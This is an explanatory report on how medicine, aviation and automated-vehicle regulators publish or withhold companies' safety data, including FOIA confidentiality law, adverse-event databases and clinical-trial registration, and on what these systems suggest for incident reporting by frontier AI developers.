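# Public release of company safety data in medicine and aviation, and its lessons for frontier AI reporting

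## What safety data is and who can see it

Safety data is information about harm or risk from a product or an operation. It includes test results, reports of harm, and reports of near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Most of it starts inside companies. Drug makers run trials of their own drugs, airline crews report problems to their airlines first, and frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) test their models before anyone else can use them.

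Three long-running US systems make some of this information public. ClinicalTrials.gov is a public registry where researchers enter a study's planned methods and outcomes before anyone knows the results. Federal law also requires that the results of many of those studies be posted by a deadline. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, publishes reports of adverse events, meaning harm that follows the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds and NASA runs, collects confidential accounts from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers. NASA publishes some of them after removing identifying details.

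People who want similar reporting for AI have looked to these older systems. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, draws on health, transport and digital security to propose adverse-event reporting for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine safety-critical industries for the same purpose.

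### The company usually knows first

A company generally knows more about its product's risks than its regulator does, as Gailmard and colleagues point out, because it develops and tests the product and hears the complaints. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, manufacturers send in more than 95% of the reports in the FDA's main medical device database. The FDA therefore learns of device failures mostly from the companies that sold the devices. Manufacturers must report an event within 30 days of hearing about it, or within five working days for certain high-risk events, but they often miss the deadline. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the share of late reports, among those with usable dates, as 22.4% for the highest-risk class of device and 6.9% for the lowest. The researchers could not determine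 why manufacturers were late.

Companies have reasons to be slow to disclose, though. Public reports can lose them sales. In KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, a former device-company manager says a sales representative can print out the publicly filed problems with one device, ignore whatever companies have filed out of public view, and offer the doctor another product. Disclosure may also lead to lawsuits. In *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis cautions companies that the FDA's new, more searchable database may encourage plaintiffs' lawyers to run their own analyses. And an honest explanation of why a product failed may have to reveal to competitors how it works. The company that discloses bears all of these risks, while most of the benefit goes to patients, passengers and rival firms.

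### Three kinds of safety data

In a **planned test**, the company chooses the question, the method and the number of subjects, and outsiders may never learn that the test took place. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, warned publicly in 2023 that advanced AI could make biological attacks easier. The evidence came from internal studies with domain experts. Anthropic had not published it when Gailmard and colleagues wrote in 2025, so the public could not check his conclusion.

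A **report of harm in use** is different because people outside the company know about some of the cases. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, was helping to remove an appendix when the surgical stapler, a device that cuts and seals tissue, locked up. He searched the FDA's public database for similar failures and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had either met a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. KFF Health News later found that in 2016 companies filed 84 stapler reports publicly and nearly 10,000 in a second database that only the FDA could read, so only the manufacturers and the agency could see how many failures had been reported.

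Reports of harm also tend to lack a denominator, the amount of use needed to turn a count of events into a rate. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, a study of reports about a blood-pressure treatment, could not give complication rates or compare the competing devices because the FDA's database does not include the number of procedures that doctors performed. Planned tests have a denominator because the testers know how many subjects they enrolled.

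The standard example of a **report of a near miss** is the one that led to NASA's reporting system. In late 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. The pilots told their company, which had no way to pass the warning to other airlines. Six weeks later, according to NASA (2021), the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood air traffic control in the same way on approach to Dulles airport and hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A near miss leaves no wreckage or injured patient, and sometimes only the people who made the mistake know about it, so a reporting system has to make those people willing to report it.

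Wei and Heim use "incident" to mean both harm and near misses, and they note that the AI field had no agreed definition as of July 2025.

### Four reasons for withholding

Some safety data has commercial value. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Trade secrets and commercial or financial information which is privileged or confidential* (2012) defines a trade secret, for the FDA's purposes, as a "commercially valuable plan, formula, process, or device" that a company uses to make its goods and that took innovation or substantial effort. The FDA does not release trade secrets or confidential commercial information, which is business information that isn't a trade secret but that the law may still let a company keep from the public. The remedy is to remove the formula and publish the rest, since few accounts of an injury need the formula to make sense.

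Lost sales are a harder problem. Cutting passages does not solve it, because the safety facts themselves frighten buyers. A duty that binds every competitor in the same way helps, and the staplers show what happens without one. Medtronic, which owns one of the two major makers, told KFF Health News that it had used reporting exemptions until July 2017. Ethicon, the other major maker, said it had not. A surgeon who compared the two brands in the public database during those years would have seen differences that partly reflected how the companies filed their reports.

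The **privacy of individuals** is easier to protect. Readers seldom need a patient's name to judge whether a device is safe, so little is lost by removing it. The FDA publishes adverse-event reports but must withhold information that identifies individual patients or consumers, and researchers can still use what remains. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer*, a study of a gel that doctors use in radiotherapy, needed neither ethics-board approval nor patients' consent, because the public data contain no patient information. Removing names is not always enough, since an age and a diagnosis can sometimes identify a person who has a rare condition or lives in a small town.

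**Fear of punishment** can also discourage reporting. Wei and Heim observe that a voluntary system in which people report directly to a regulator will fail if the prospect of fines keeps them away. Editing the published text does not address this fear, because the reporter is afraid of the official who reads the original, so the remedy has to limit what that official can see or do. FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* lists confidentiality and limited immunity as the two protections that NASA's system offers. Limited immunity is a promise not to impose certain penalties, subject to exceptions. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspended licence, unless the event involved a crime or an accident.

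Organisations also fear that safety information they share will become public. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an October 2026 order that generally exempts safety information from public-records requests if industry participants volunteer it through a joint safety partnership with the FAA. The FAA argued that participants might hold back sensitive information if the public could later obtain it. The agency may still publish de-identified or aggregated findings, and the protection does not cover reckless conduct or deliberate falsification.

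Last, **the information itself can be dangerous**. A detailed account of how an AI model helped a tester with a biological weapon would also help someone who wanted to build one. Deleting names or granting immunity does not reduce that danger. The remedy is to limit who sees the details and when. A qualified body outside the company gets the full account, the public gets the finding and its severity without the method, and further detail can follow once a fix exists. Of the four reasons, this is probably the easiest to abuse, since outsiders cannot judge the claim without reading the material. It also matters much more for AI than for aviation, where a pilot's account of a misheard instruction, for example, is of no use to an attacker.

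### Four forms of release

An invented incident makes the trade-offs easier to see. Suppose a manufacturer, Corvane, holds this **full record**:

> On 3 March 2026 at Eastmere General Hospital, nurse Ana Reyes set a Corvane P2 infusion pump to give Thomas Hale, 71, 5.0 ml of morphine solution an hour. She pressed the decimal key twice quickly, and the pump dropped the decimal point and ran at 50 ml an hour. Mr Hale stopped breathing, and staff revived him. Corvane's engineers traced the fault to the keypad routine in software version 4.1 (code attached). Corvane has received 15 such complaints. Hospitals use about 9,000 P2 pumps.

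If all of this is public, another hospital can check its own pumps, a rival's engineers can look for the same bug, and anyone can calculate that there has been one complaint for every 600 pumps. But the patient's medical history is also public, the nurse's name is attached to an overdose, and competitors have some of Corvane's code.

A **redacted record** is the same document after someone has removed selected passages:

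> On 3 March 2026 at Eastmere General Hospital, nurse █████ set a Corvane P2 infusion pump to give █████, ██, 5.0 ml of morphine solution an hour. She pressed the decimal key twice in quick succession. The pump dropped the decimal point and ran at 50 ml an hour. █████ stopped breathing, and staff revived him. Corvane's engineers traced the fault to ██████████. Corvane has received 15 such complaints. Hospitals use about █████ P2 pumps.

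The redactions hide what caused the complaints and how many pumps were in use. Fifteen complaints would be far more worrying from 500 pumps than from 50,000. The reader still knows which pump to worry about, and the black bars show where information is missing, so a journalist or a lawyer can dispute a particular redaction.

For a **de-identified record**, an editor removes whatever would show which person or company the report concerns:

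In March 2026 a hospital nurse setting an infusion pump to give a patient 5.0 ml of morphine solution an hour pressed the decimal key twice in quick succession. The pump dropped the decimal point and ran at 50 ml an hour. The patient stopped breathing, but staff revived them.

Nurses everywhere can still learn from the de-identified version to be more careful with the decimal key. But no hospital can tell whether it owns the faulty model, and a reader who finds two such stories cannot tell whether they describe the same event. Checking the original reports may be impossible. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that NASA destroys its original reports after processing them. How much an editor removes also depends on policy. According to the FAA, the aviation records omitted even the aircraft's make and model until 1995. De-identification does not help when the content itself is dangerous,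 since the version above still includes the exact keystrokes that cause an overdose.

An **aggregate release** gives totals or summaries in place of individual reports:

> Infusion pumps, January to March 2026. Wrong dose delivered: 212 reports.

The aggregate leaves out what happened in each case. A reader might notice that 212 is higher than last quarter's figure but could not say why. Real aggregates can give even less detail. The largest category of device problem in openFDA, the FDA's public data service, was "Failure to Osseointegrate" (an implant did not bond with the bone), with 172,790 reports in counts last updated on 8 September 2026. The fourth largest, with 72,988, was "Adverse Event Without Identified Device or Use Problem".

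Public totals can also undercount harm because one report may cover many injuries. KFF Health News found that makers of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant, could file one public "injury" report and attach a spreadsheet of as many as 1,175 injuries that only the FDA would see. The FDA said it ended its main summary-reporting programme in 2019. But *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in the medical journal *The BMJ* that found summary reporting had continued under unpublished exemptions. Eleven percent of the summary reports were wrongly labelled as covering a single event, which left nearly 12,000 adverse events out of the count.

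### The three systems compared

Reporting can be mandatory or voluntary, a distinction that Dixon and Frase (2024) apply to AI in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. Wei and Heim distinguish reporting by who learns the reporter's identity, which can be everyone (open reporting), only the body that receives the report (confidential), or nobody (anonymous). NASA's system is voluntary and confidential. The FDA's is mandatory for manufacturers and voluntary for doctors and patients, and anyone can search its device reports by manufacturer or brand name, as Boldrick and Fitzgerald (2026) explain in *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction to the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring*.

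In March 2026 the FDA launched a single database to replace seven older ones, which together received about 6 million reports a year. It also began publishing reports in real time instead of quarterly. It planned to add medical devices by the end of May 2026.

| | ClinicalTrials.gov | FDA adverse-event databases | NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | The trial's sponsor or lead investigator | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals; also doctors and patients | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and other aviation workers |
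| **Compulsory?** | Yes, for most trials of FDA-regulated products after the earliest phase | Yes for companies and, with devices, hospitals; no for doctors and patients | No |
| **Who receives the report** | The National Library of Medicine | The FDA | NASA, which keeps the reporter's identity from the FAA |
| **Company named?** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **What the public sees** | The study plan, then summary results | Individual reports without patient identities; some summary reports | De-identified accounts of the events that analysts select |
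| **How soon** | Plan: within 21 days of the first enrolment. Results: generally within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome, with delays allowed | In real time for drugs and vaccines since March 2026; previously quarterly for drugs | After screening (within five working days), analysis and de-identification |

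## When the law lets a company keep safety data secret

Once a company gives safety data to a US federal agency, anyone may ask the agency for a copy. The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 makes federal records public unless one of nine exemptions applies. Companies rely mostly on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and "commercial or financial information obtained from a person and privileged or ..." (FOIA Wiki, *Exemption 4*). A "person" can be a company. Congress did not define "confidential", and its meaning has changed several times since.

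### A request, step by step

Suppose a journalist wants the FDA's file on Corvane, the fictional pump maker whose pump gave a patient ten times his dose because of a keypad fault. The file contains the engineers' explanation of the fault, some of Corvane's code, the number of complaints and the number of pumps in use.

1. The journalist writes to the FDA and describes the records. She need not give a reason. The FDA has 20 working days to decide, or 30 in unusual circumstances, and if it misses the deadline she can go straight to court.
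2. The FDA notifies Corvane. An executive order of 1987 requires agencies to warn a company before they release records that may be confidential.
3. Corvane objects. It lists the passages that it wants the FDA to withhold and explains why.
4. The FDA decides. Corvane's objection does not bind it, and it must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the confidential passages. If it overrules Corvane, it gives its reasons and a release date, which leaves Corvane time to sue.
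5. Either side can go to court. If the journalist sues, usually after an appeal within the agency, a judge looks at the question afresh and the FDA has to justify what it withheld. If Corvane sues to stop the release, lawyers call the case a reverse-FOIA suit, and the judge asks only whether the FDA acted lawfully and reasonably.

Corvane could not base its suit on Exemption 4 alone. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the exemptions permit an agency to withhold records but do not require it to. Companies therefore turn to the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute that forbids federal employees to release confidential business data without legal authority. Courts have read that statute as covering at least the same data as Exemption 4. So an agency that finds a company's data confidential usually can't choose to publish it, even if the public would find it useful.

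### What counts as confidential

Few disputes over safety data depend on whether the data is a trade secret. Courts once used a definition broad enough to cover almost any information that gave a business an edge. In 1983 the DC Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies, rejected that definition, which the FDA was then using. The court adopted a narrower one that did not cover the results of safety tests on lens implants, and the FDA later changed its rule to match. Corvane's code might qualify as a trade secret, but its complaint count would have to be "confidential" to stay secret.

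The leading test for whether information was confidential came from *National Parks and Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), a dispute over the finances of businesses that operated in national parks. The DC Circuit held that information was confidential if releasing it would probably make such information harder for the government to obtain in future or cause "substantial competitive harm", as Midpage's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) summarizes it. The harm had to come from rivals using the information. Bad publicity did not count, although NASA cited the commercial welfare of airlines in 2007 when it refused to release a survey of pilots. Under this test, Corvane could probably have protected its code but not the number of complaints.

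The test did not count the public benefit of disclosure. In 1999 the campaign group Public Citizen asked the DC Circuit for records of drug studies that a company had abandoned over health or safety concerns. It argued that other companies could then avoid repeating dangerous trials. The court refused to weigh that benefit against the harm to the company. This seems to me too narrow an idea of what safety records are for, but Exemption 4 still gives no extra weight to a finding that could save lives.

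In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the DC Circuit gave stronger protection to information that companies volunteer. An anti-nuclear group wanted safety reports that the nuclear industry's institute had shared voluntarily with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The court kept the *National Parks* test for information that the government compels. Volunteered information became confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public, with no need to show that release would cause harm. The judges reasoned that companies would stop volunteering information if they expected it to be published.

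The Supreme Court also rejected the harm test for information that companies must give the government. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store received in food stamp payments. A trial judge found that any competitive harm would not be substantial, and the department declined to appeal. FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020) recounts that the stores' trade association appealed instead and lost again before winning at the Supreme Court in 2019. Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Invalidates the Requirement to Show "Substantial Competitive Harm"* (2019) notes that appeals courts had applied the old test for decades.

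Under the new test, information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and the government received it "under an assurance of privacy", according to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Corvane's complaint count could now qualify along with its code, if Corvane had kept the count private and the FDA had promised to do the same. The Court did not decide whether information stays confidential without such a promise. Justice Breyer and two colleagues would have kept a harm test but required only "genuine" harm.

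### The harm requirement of 2016

By then Congress had added a separate requirement, which did not apply to the newspaper's older request. Since 2016 an agency may withhold a record only if it "reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest protected by an exemption", or if another law forbids disclosure. According to FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard*, Congress was worried that agencies were overusing the exemptions, and was most concerned about the one for internal deliberations, not the one for business data.

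The effect of the requirement to show harm depends on what Exemption 4 protects. If it protects the company's commercial interests, the agency has to explain how a release would damage them. If it protects privacy itself, every release does harm and the requirement adds nothing. A federal judge in California took roughly this second view in 2019.

The first appeals court to decide the question ruled that the harm that counts is harm to a company's commercial interests. Charles Seife, a journalist, had asked the FDA for records that the drug company Sarepta submitted to win approval for a muscular dystrophy drug. The FDA released over 45,000 pages during the lawsuit but redacted some of them (*Seife v. FDA*, 2022). The Second Circuit required a showing of competitive harm, though not "substantial" harm (Crowell & Moring, 2022). Seife still lost because the judges found that the FDA had met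 that standard. A company therefore has to point to some commercial damage, but less than it needed before 2019, which is close to what Justice Breyer had proposed.

### Laws that decide in advance

Congress can avoid these arguments by deciding in advance whether a type of record will be public. It can order publication, as it did for many clinical trial results in 2007. It can also exempt a class of reports from disclosure, and Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act then excludes them from the Act's disclosure requirement. For example, a 1996 law lets the FAA withhold volunteered safety information if it finds that disclosure would discourage people from volunteering it. States can do the same under their own records laws, and California has exempted reports of critical safety incidents at frontier AI developers.

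Courts expect a statutory exemption from disclosure to be clear. Congress passed a law requiring vehicle and tyre makers to send early warnings of possible defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Tyre makers argued that the same law kept the data secret, but the DC Circuit disagreed in 2008. Automotive Fleet's *Appeals Court Rules Government Can't Withhold Car Accident Data from Public* (2008) predicted that the ruling would open the data to journalists and consumer groups.

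A company may regard its test results as property and may also object that a law ordering their publication violates the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23 million on health, safety and environmental studies of its pesticides, made that argument against a 1978 law that opened health and safety data to the public. A 1972 law had barred the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from disclosing data that contained or related to trade secrets, and according to the Department of Justice, litigation over those words had effectively blocked the release of health and safety data. The 1978 law still protected formulas and manufacturing processes, and it barred the EPA from knowingly giving the health and safety data to companies that sold pesticides abroad.

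In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that Monsanto's data could be property. But whether publishing the data counted as a "taking" of that property depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said at the time | Would publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No specific promise of secrecy | No |
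| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would keep trade secrets confidential if the company marked them | It could be, and the government would then owe compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA could publish health and safety data | No |

Monsanto did not have to seek approval for its pesticides, and if it did so after 1978, it knew the terms. The Court would not stop the EPA from publishing even the data submitted between 1972 and 1978, because Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards. Justice O'Connor, who otherwise joined the opinion, thought publishing the pre-1972 data would also be a taking.

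The ruling gives regulators a strong reason to announce their publication rules before they collect data. A regulator that promises secrecy and later publishes the data may have to pay, but one that gives notice at the start probably won't. Such rules already existed at the time. Lee (1984), arguing for the government as Solicitor General, pointed out that one made safety data on new food additives public.

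### The European approach

In the European Union, two drug companies tried to have whole reports treated as confidential from the outset. PTC Therapeutics had given the European Medicines Agency (EMA) a clinical study report on Translarna, which, like Sarepta's drug, treats a form of muscular dystrophy. When another drug company asked to see the report, the EMA consulted PTC and then granted access with some redactions, according to cep's *Third party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency*. MSD Animal Health brought a similar case over toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine.

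Both companies argued for a general presumption of confidentiality, which would let the EMA refuse a request without examining each passage. In January 2020 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected this argument and upheld the releases. The EMA could examine the reports passage by passage, and a company that wanted more redactions had to explain how releasing particular passages would harm its commercial interests. A purely hypothetical risk was not enough. The Court did not follow the opinion that its Advocate General, a legal adviser, had given before the ruling. According to Bore (2020), in *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents*, that opinion had surprised many observers.

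Agencies in both the US and the EU redact passages and release the rest, so the two differ less in practice than it may seem. The larger difference is that EU law lets an overriding public interest defeat a claim of commercial harm, which Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act does not. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also has a separate policy of publishing trial reports without waiting for a request.

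### Crash reports on automated vehicles

Since 2021, an NHTSA Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which do all of the driving in at least some conditions. The order also covers "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. Companies must report a crash within five days of learning of it if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before impact and someone was killed or taken to hospital, an air bag went off, or a pedestrian or cyclist was hit. They report less serious robotaxi crashes monthly.

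NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, settles most confidentiality questions in advance. Companies may claim confidentiality for only three items: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (the roads and conditions the system is meant for), and the written narrative of what happened. NHTSA tells companies that it intends to publish everything else and is "providing no assurance to you to the contrary". It cites *Argus Leader*, using the question the Supreme Court left open in that case.

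The narrative is the most useful of the three items because it can explain why the crash happened. A company that wants to hide part of it must bracket the specific words and send NHTSA's chief counsel a separate request with supporting reasons. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the public data as redacted for information "claimed to be" confidential. So although NHTSA asks for narrow claims, a company can bracket an entire narrative and keep it out of the public file before anyone rules on the claim.

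Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla had redacted 99.9% of the narratives in its driver-assistance crash reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota had redacted almost none. Tesla also files about 85% of all such reports, perhaps because its customers drive the most miles with these systems. If those figures are right, the public cannot read roughly five in six of the narratives.

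Lambert, who writes for the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, has tried to work around the redactions by matching the city, vehicle and time in each report to local news stories. This is slow, and it can identify a crash without showing why it happened. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) links one report to a crash that killed a man on Route 55. Tesla's filing confirmed that driver assistance was on, but readers still could not see the company's account of what the car did.

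*The Washington Post* sued NHTSA for Tesla's data. Tesla argued that competitors could use it to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, according to The Drive. Mealey's' *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reported in April that a federal judge in Washington had let NHTSA withhold the narratives and version data after finding that their release would cause competitive harm. The judge was not persuaded that releasing the operational-domain data would cause such harm. The 2016 harm requirement therefore changed the outcome for only one of the three fields, and Lambert found in September that Tesla was still redacting that field in its public reports.

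Tesla's robotaxi reports give some idea of what a redacted narrative contains. Tesla had been the only robotaxi operator to redact every narrative, while Waymo, Zoox and others published detailed accounts. In May 2026 it refiled all 17 of its reports with the narratives visible, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* summarised them. In six of the 17, the Tesla was standing still when someone else hit it. In two others, a remote operator had taken over and driven the car into a metal fence or a construction barricade. These accounts contain little that would obviously help a rival engineer. They show which crashes were probably Tesla's responsibility, and several make the company look better than the number of crashes alone did. Driver-assistance narratives may contain more technical detail, but outsiders cannot check.

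Consumer Reports (2026) accepts that some technical specifications deserve protection, but argues that details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential". In a June 2026 letter, Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA why it let Tesla redact such details, and pointed out that the agency's chief counsel appears to have the power to reject confidentiality claims (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). NHTSA had said in May that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, even to state governments, and that it would keep reviewing what it could publish.

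NHTSA has used the reports even though the public sees only redacted versions. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) counts 1,304 alleged crashes reported between June and December 2025. It adds that follow-up with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls by July 2026. But the redactions prevent the public from judging whether NHTSA opened the right investigations.

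The problem extends beyond crash reports. Rivers reported in November that the public version of Tesla's answers to 21 NHTSA questions about its new Cybercab contained no information (*Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, 2026).

NHTSA is now drafting a regulation to replace the Standing General Order. It could use that regulation to tell companies that it will publish future crash narratives, perhaps excluding specific technical details. Companies would then know the terms before they filed, as Monsanto did after 1978, although they could still challenge the rule in court.

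## How clinical trials are registered and their results published

FDA reviewers, who saw unpublished trials as well as published ones, counted only about half of antidepressant trials as successes. A doctor who relied on medical journals in the early 2000s would have concluded that almost every trial had succeeded.

The FDA knew more because it kept, in effect, a private registry. A company that wants to sell a drug must tell the agency about every trial it intends to rely on, including how it will collect and analyse the data, and must later report the results by those same methods. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used the FDA's reviews to identify 74 trials, with 12,564 patients, of 12 antidepressants that the agency had approved between 1987 and 2004. They then looked for a journal article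 on each trial. For the eight older drugs, they used reviews that colleagues had obtained through the Freedom of Information Act.

| The FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive anyway | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| **Total** | **74** | **40** | **11** | **23** |

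A "questionable" trial was neither positive nor clearly negative, for example because the drug failed on the main outcome but did well on several secondary ones. Journals published 51 of the 74 trials, and 48 of those 51 (94%) looked positive. The FDA judged 38 of the 74 (51%) to be positive.

The 11 articles that contradicted the FDA are in some ways more troubling than the missing ones. In each of those trials, the drug had not convincingly outperformed the placebo on the primary outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the most important measurement. Each article presented a different result as the main one, and nine omitted the primary outcome. This is an easy way to make an ineffective drug look good. If a drug does nothing and researchers test 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of appearing significant, the probability of at least one significant result is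 about 64%.

Turner and colleagues also compared how well the drugs seemed to work. They used a standard effect size, which is the difference between the average results on drug and placebo, divided by the spread of patients' results. It was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published results exaggerated the benefit by about a third. The benefit was exaggerated for all 12 drugs, by between 11% and 69%. The drugs still did better than placebo on average in the FDA's data.

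The study could not determine whether companies had not submitted the articles or journals had rejected them. It also left out articles that pooled several trials, so a few of the 23 "missing" trials may have been published in that form. The study measured benefits but not harms. However, a company that leaves a trial unpublished withholds the side effects along with the disappointing results, which can make a drug look safer as well as more effective.

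Researchers had known for decades that positive results tend to be published and the rest put away. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) recounts that Robert Rosenthal coined the term "file drawer problem" for this tendency in 1979. But researchers had no public list of the trials that should have been in the journals.

### From a voluntary list to a legal duty

In 1997, Congress ordered a public list of clinical trials, mainly so that patients with serious or life-threatening diseases could find trials of experimental drugs. The list, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in February 2000. It did not publish trial results, and the law did not cover many trials.

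Medical journals then gave researchers a reason to register the other trials. From 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the editors of several leading journals, required researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients if they wanted to publish it in a member journal. A company that wanted to publish a successful trial in one of these journals therefore had to register it before knowing the result, but the editors could not make anyone publish an unsuccessful one.

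Section 801 of the FDA Amendments Act of 2007 required companies to register a wider range of trials from December 2007, to post results for approved products from September 2008, and to include adverse events from September 2009. Congress left the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to decide one of the hardest questions, which was whether companies should also have to post results for products that the FDA had not approved and might never approve. HHS is the parent department of both the FDA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose library runs the registry.

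HHS took nine years to decide that the duty should also cover unapproved products. NIH's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), usually known as the Final Rule, made that change from 18 January 2017. HHS estimated that the rule would cost $59.6 million a year, mostly for staff time spent preparing and submitting data. HHS also interpreted the law as exempting older trials that had ended before the FDA approved the product. Charles Seife, the journalist who sued for Sarepta's records, and a co-plaintiff challenged that interpretation, and a federal court rejected it in 2020 for products that the FDA later approved.

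### One trial from start to finish

Suppose a company called Merrow wants to test MR-7, an unapproved pill for chronic back pain. It plans to give MR-7 to 200 adults in Ohio and a placebo to another 200, and to compare the two groups' pain scores after 12 weeks.

**Is the trial covered?** The rule applies to trials that assign people to a treatment, study an FDA-regulated product and have a link to the United States, such as a US site. Merrow's trial qualifies. The rule exempts phase 1 drug trials and small feasibility studies of devices. Phase 1 trials are the first small tests in people and largely study safety and dose, so exempting them leaves out some of the earliest evidence of harm. A separate NIH policy covers the phase 1 trials that NIH funds. More than half of the nearly 900 public comments on the draft rule were almost identical letters asking HHS to cover all trials, and HHS replied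 that Congress had not given it that choice.

Merrow enrols its first volunteer on 4 March 2024 and must register the trial within 21 days, by 25 March. The entry gives the trial's design, planned size and sponsor, along with every primary and secondary outcome and when Merrow will measure it. NIH posts a drug trial's entry within 30 days and gives it a unique number, which lets anyone link the trial to later articles about it. The 21-day deadline is looser than the journal editors' rule, but Merrow is unlikely to learn much about a 12-week outcome in three weeks.

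Merrow must update the entry at least once a year, and within 30 days for important changes such as a halt in recruitment. If it stops the trial early, it must say why. Suppose Merrow finds that MR-7 helped after six weeks but not after 12, and changes the primary outcome to "pain at six weeks". The registry will show the new outcome, but the current rule, *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (eCFR, 2016), requires NIH to keep the earlier versions public too. A journal editor can then catch the kind of switch that readers of the 11 antidepressant articles could not easily see. The registry does not stop a company from switching outcomes, and someone has to compare the versions to notice a switch.

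**Results.** The clock starts on the primary completion date, when researchers take the last measurement for the primary outcome. If that is 30 June 2025, Merrow's results are due by 30 June 2026, whether MR-7 worked or not. Merrow has to fill in tables that show:

- how many people started and finished in each group
- the participants' age, sex and other starting characteristics
- the result for every primary and secondary outcome, with the statistical tests
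- the adverse events in each group

It must also submit the protocol, which is the full written plan of the trial, and the plan for the statistical analysis.

The adverse-event data go into three tables. One lists every type of serious event, such as a death, a hospital stay or a lasting disability. Another lists the other events that affected more than 5% of any group, and the third gives deaths from any cause. Merrow's main figures might look like this:

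| Event | MR-7 (200 people) | Placebo (200 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious: liver injury | 4 | 0 |
| Other: nausea | 31 | 12 |
| Deaths from any cause | 1 | 1 |

Unlike the 15 complaints about Corvane's pump, these counts come with a denominator and a comparison group. A reader can see that 2% of the people who took MR-7 had a liver injury and that nobody on placebo did. Four cases are too few to settle whether the pill caused the injuries, but they would give anyone planning a similar trial a reason to monitor patients' livers. The 5% threshold does leave gaps. If nine people on MR-7 and two on placebo had dizzy spells that were not serious, Merrow could leave them out. The rule also does not require a company to collect data on adverse events beyond those specified in its protocol.

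Merrow does not have to write a summary in plain language. Congress had asked for one only if companies could write it without being misleading or promotional, and HHS found no evidence that they reliably could. The tables are less easily turned into advertising than a summary would be, but most patients will find them harder to read.

Software checks Merrow's submission for obvious problems, and then a reviewer reads it for errors and inconsistencies. Merrow has 25 days to correct or address problems in its results. NIH must post the results within 30 days of receiving them. Reviewers check whether an entry is clear and complete, but not whether it is true. Submitting a false entry is illegal. A company that does so or misses a deadline can be fined, and a university can lose federal grants. Officials have seldom imposed these penalties.

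### Three protections for companies

The most important protection is the **certified delay**. Merrow can delay posting its results if, before the normal deadline, it certifies that it intends to continue developing MR-7 and is seeking approval or "may at a future date" seek it. Merrow names the product but does not have to supply evidence of its plans. The delay lasts up to two years from the certification, so if Merrow certifies on 29 June 2026, it can withhold the results until 29 June 2028, almost three years after the trial's main measurements ended.

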